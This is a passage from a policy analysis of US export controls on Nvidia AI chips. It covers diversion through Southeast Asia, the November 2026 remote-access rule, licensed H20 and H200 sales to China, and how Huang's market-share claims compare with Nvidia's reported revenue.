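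The gap shows that servers take an indirect route, which is not in itself illegal, and the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The prices are stronger evidence of diversion, because shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a machine, far above the price of an ordinary server. The suspicious trade came to at least $11 billion in 2026. But prices cannot establish which chips the servers contained, and Washington had licensed some Nvidia sales to China. The figures therefore make large-scale diversion likely but do not prove the total. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which stricter rules for Southeast Asia would not stop.

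In November 2026, the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, according to the analyst Nick Patience. He thought the investigation raised questions about export compliance across Southeast Asia. Megaspeed has said it follows the law.

### The November 2026 rule

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports alleged that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, saying that he posed no national security risk. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump, citing the attorney general, said there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The board's investigation continues. The allegations make it harder for Huang to ask Washington to trust Nvidia's account of where its chips go, though they have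 no bearing on whether his argument is right.

Three days after the resignation, BIS released the replacement rule it had promised in 2025. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. The White House evidently did not leave the rule to BIS, the agency that normally handles such matters. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

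The rule took effect on 19 November. It restored the older licence requirements for the countries covered in 2023 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips might be diverted from them. The requirement for these five countries excludes buyers with an American headquarters or parent company if the seller reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian rival. Finkle's objection to market rigging could have covered the same advantage for American cloud companies in 2025, although this advantage also puts more of the stack's data-centre layer in American hands.

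The other main provision covers remote access worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a cluster between them. A data centre that already provided more than this has 90 days to obtain a licence, or it may face restrictions on future exports. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier rental deals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so some operators may have to defend deals they had thought lawful.

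With 758 H100s, a Chinese company could still complete the training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations described earlier in about seven and a half months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old control on weights, would take more than ten years. The company could get more chips by renting from several unconnected operators and staying under the limit with each, but training a single large model that way is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions is easy to divide among separate groups of chips, so the limit will probably hinder training much more than everyday use.

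The new rule restores the part of the AI Diffusion Rule aimed at China. It is stricter in one respect, because the old rule's certificate for allied buyers concerned rentals large enough to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, which takes far more than 758 H100s. Most of the rest of the old rule is gone. India and Poland no longer face a limit on their total computing power, BIS dropped the control on model weights, and Washington no longer has a standard set of conditions under which governments can earn more chips. BIS still claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips worldwide, and it kept an exception that lets manufacturers move them through the supply chain.

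This outcome suits Huang's larger aim better than the 2025 rule. Nvidia can sell without a numerical limit to most of the countries whose supply Biden's officials wanted to ration, and BIS again described the worldwide adoption of American technology as a goal. The burden falls on Southeast Asia. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries there, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. Chinese companies could still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because chips that stay in the country are not exported.

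## Selling chips to China

China is the hardest case for Huang's argument because it is both a customer and the rival. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington blocked Nvidia's AI chip sales there, then allowed them and took a share of the proceeds, and Beijing held back most of the sales Washington had allowed.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, a chip it had designed to stay just under the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplier contracts tied to a chip it could not sell. In July the administration reversed course. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made Huang's argument more bluntly on television, saying the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to the American technology stack.

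US officials granted some licences that summer, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The US government expected 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, which had reached only about $50 million by November (Nvidia, 2025). Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and Chinese officials discouraged domestic firms from buying the H20.

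In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By total processing performance (TPP), the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, which the administration had blocked eight months earlier. In return for allowing the sales, the government would collect 25%. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how the arrangement routed them through the United States, where Nvidia paid the 25% as an import tariff before sending them on. This was probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

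The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

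- the exports will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples in the United States before export;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips.

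The easier review covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan, so chips had to go through the United States and incur the tariff. BIS also kept the presumption for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so on paper Alibaba could get an H200 more easily in Hangzhou than in Johor, Malaysia.

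Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In late August, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) that each company could buy up to 100,000, and that ByteDance and Tencent had recently received about 10,000 each. Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia still forecast no revenue from China's data centres. Beijing's import restrictions held back sales, and Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion for surplus H200s.

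About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show licensed sales to China of less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. Those sales would average under $5,500 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of these chips as sales, or other sellers had brought them to Hong Kong, or the number is too high.

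On 17 November, while Huang was out of his post, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had also left such sales out of its forecast. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The halt cost Nvidia little, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the quarter's data-centre revenue.

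### From 95% to "practically zero"

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "three -- four years ago" Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market and that "today we have practically zero", according to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026). At Computex in May 2025, he had put the share at 50%, down from 95% four years earlier. He therefore dated the 95% share to 2021 in one statement and to 2022 or 2023 in the other, and the export controls began between those dates. Nvidia does not publish its share of the Chinese market, so outsiders have to estimate it from the company's revenue.

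| Period | Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the year to January 2025, while the 2022 and 2023 export controls were both in force. Nvidia may still have lost market share, because Chinese demand for AI chips was growing fast, but the controls had not pushed it out of the market, and its sales there fell only after the H20 decision.

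The $12.4 billion measures something different from "practically zero", which it seems to contradict. Nvidia again classifies sales by the direct customer's headquarters, and it includes every product, from gaming cards to networking equipment. Sales to a Beijing-based server maker count as Chinese even if it ships the finished machines to Europe, while chips that reach China inside a Taiwanese company's servers count as Taiwanese.

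In the quarter to July 2026, Chinese customers spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia, including less than $0.9 billion on licensed Hopper chips. Much of the remaining sum, at least $7 billion, was probably spent on data-centre equipment, either networking gear or chips for sites outside China. Nvidia's worldwide sales of all other products came to $7.2 billion, and Chinese customers are very unlikely to have bought nearly all of them.

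"Practically zero" fairly describes legal AI chip sales inside China for most of 2026 and again after the November halt, but not for the quarter in between. If the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, as Huang predicted, the $2.4 billion sold in those three months was almost a fifth of the market for that period. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead*, also compared Huang's claim of zero with the $3.2 billion that Reuters found in Chinese procurement records. Such records can show that somebody bought Nvidia products without showing that Nvidia sold them to that buyer.

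The claim also leaves out smuggled chips. Huang told the same hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). One estimate is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Smuggled chips run CUDA just as licensed ones do. Nvidia has lost most of its revenue from AI chips in China, but it has lost much less by Huang's own measure, which is the platform developers write their software for.

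Washington caused the 2025 collapse in chip sales to China. Responsibility for 2026 is more mixed, because Washington had licensed far more H200s than Beijing let in.

### How far Huawei has come

That smuggling estimate appears in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also collected estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. When he testified in June 2026, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on the market for three months and still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

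Comparing single chips makes Huawei look weaker than it is, because Huawei links hundreds of chips into one system and China has plenty of electricity to run it. Total output is a better measure, and the gap there is larger. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million expected from American companies. These are forecasts, and both Feith and the institute favour strict controls. But the forecast would have to be off by a factor of ten or more for Huawei to be anywhere near replacing Nvidia.

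According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

The H200s in Hong Kong suggest how much computing power sales could add. A B300 does two to four times as much arithmetic as an H200, depending on the precision, so 600,000 H200s are equivalent to roughly 150,000 to 300,000 B300s. If Reuters' number is right, that one stockpile held about as much computing power as the highest forecast for Huawei's whole year, and perhaps nearly twice as much.

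### More computing power for Chinese labs and the military

Feith's main objection to the sales follows from these numbers. He thinks computing power will probably decide the AI race, since China already has the engineers, the energy and a government willing to spend. Chips sold there would help Chinese companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and export both to other countries. American chip makers would gain, but the model and cloud layers of the American stack would face stronger competition.

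Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. A year later, at Davos, he compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so Amodei has a commercial interest too.

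At the December hearing Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to letting "the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us", according to Hendrix. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, asked Huang whether the United States should also sell China nuclear missiles. Huang said it should not, but that older chips were "far inferior" to what Americans have. He added that more sales mean more tax revenue for the armed forces. But the 25% tariff on $50 billion of sales would bring in at most $12.5 billion, a little over 1% of a US defence budget of around $1 trillion.

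The H200 is indeed "far inferior" to Nvidia's newest systems. But China's alternative is a Huawei chip, and the H200 is better than any chip China can make in quantity.

In a television interview in July 2025, Huang said China's armed forces would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. Some evidence against this comes from a Reuters report, cited by Feith, that two Chinese universities close to the military bought servers from Super Micro, a large Nvidia customer. But a purchase by a university does not show that the chips went into weapons research, and there is no public evidence of what Nvidia hardware has done for any Chinese weapon. Huang's argument also weakens the rest of his case, because if the threat of a cut-off is enough to keep the military from using American chips, it gives Beijing the same reason to move its companies off them.

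### Whether Beijing would stay dependent

Huang responds to the concern that chip sales arm a rival by arguing that they keep the rival dependent on American chips. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said on a 2025 earnings call, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In December 2026, he wrote to lawmakers that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry.

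Feith replies that China does not need chip controls to push it toward self-reliance. Its drive began before the controls, and it came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. He argues that loosening the chip controls "would subsidize" the Chinese industry instead of stopping it.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence so far on Huang's argument, and it supports only part of it. Officials held back a chip that their own companies wanted during a shortage. They would have had little reason to do so if imports didn't threaten domestic chip makers, so Huang is probably right that competition from Nvidia would hurt Huawei. But the decision also shows that Washington cannot bring about that competition by granting licences. Beijing let in about 10,000 chips for each of several large companies, enough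 to help with urgent work but not enough to make them give up on Huawei. Feith mentions other possible reasons for the restrictions, such as that China is holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already gets better chips through smuggling and remote access.

Huawei also currently seems to be limited more by production than by demand. Since 2019 the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep China from getting extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 delivered to Tencent adds to China's total this year without taking a sale from Huawei. The mechanism Huang describes works over a longer period. A protected market with more demand than supply gives Huawei high prices, guaranteed orders and thousands of engineers who have to make its software work, and the benefits could show around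 2030.

Nobody has good data on that longer-term effect. Measuring it would require figures on how much code Chinese developers have moved from CUDA to Huawei's software, and how this changed when H20s or H200s became available.

### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has focused on the scarcity of chips. His GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final text. Nvidia had publicly opposed the measure, saying it addressed a problem that did not exist.

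On 3 December 2026 Huang told Banks that America should have "the most advanced, first and most", and that companies should be free to sell older generations of chips around the world. Banks asked why Huang had then spent a reported $5 million lobbying "against my bill to do exactly what you're saying right now". Huang replied, "Sir, I don't know the details of your bill." The $5 million figure is Banks's, and Huang neither confirmed nor denied it in the exchange IANS reported.

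The two positions differ slightly, though Banks said they were the same. Huang's principle would let Nvidia send an H200 to Shenzhen while an American company was waiting for one, as long as Americans had been offered the newer chips. Banks's bill would have given Americans priority for the H200 as well. The January 2026 rule is closer to Banks's bill, since the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips.

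Whether sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers depends on which supplies are scarce. Nvidia's supply shortage supports Banks's argument, because H200s use the same kind of memory as newer chips. But Nvidia wrote off $0.4 billion on surplus H200s in the six months to July 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if American buyers were waiting for them. Nvidia has not published how much memory or factory time its H200s for China used, figures that would settle most of the dispute.

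Huang's version also requires someone to decide when a chip counts as old. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, suggested leaving that to the Pentagon. Huang said he would comply with any policy but that there were "always trade-offs". The question now applies to Blackwell, which Trump has said should not go to China, because Nvidia began production shipments of its successor, Rubin, in the quarter to October 2026.
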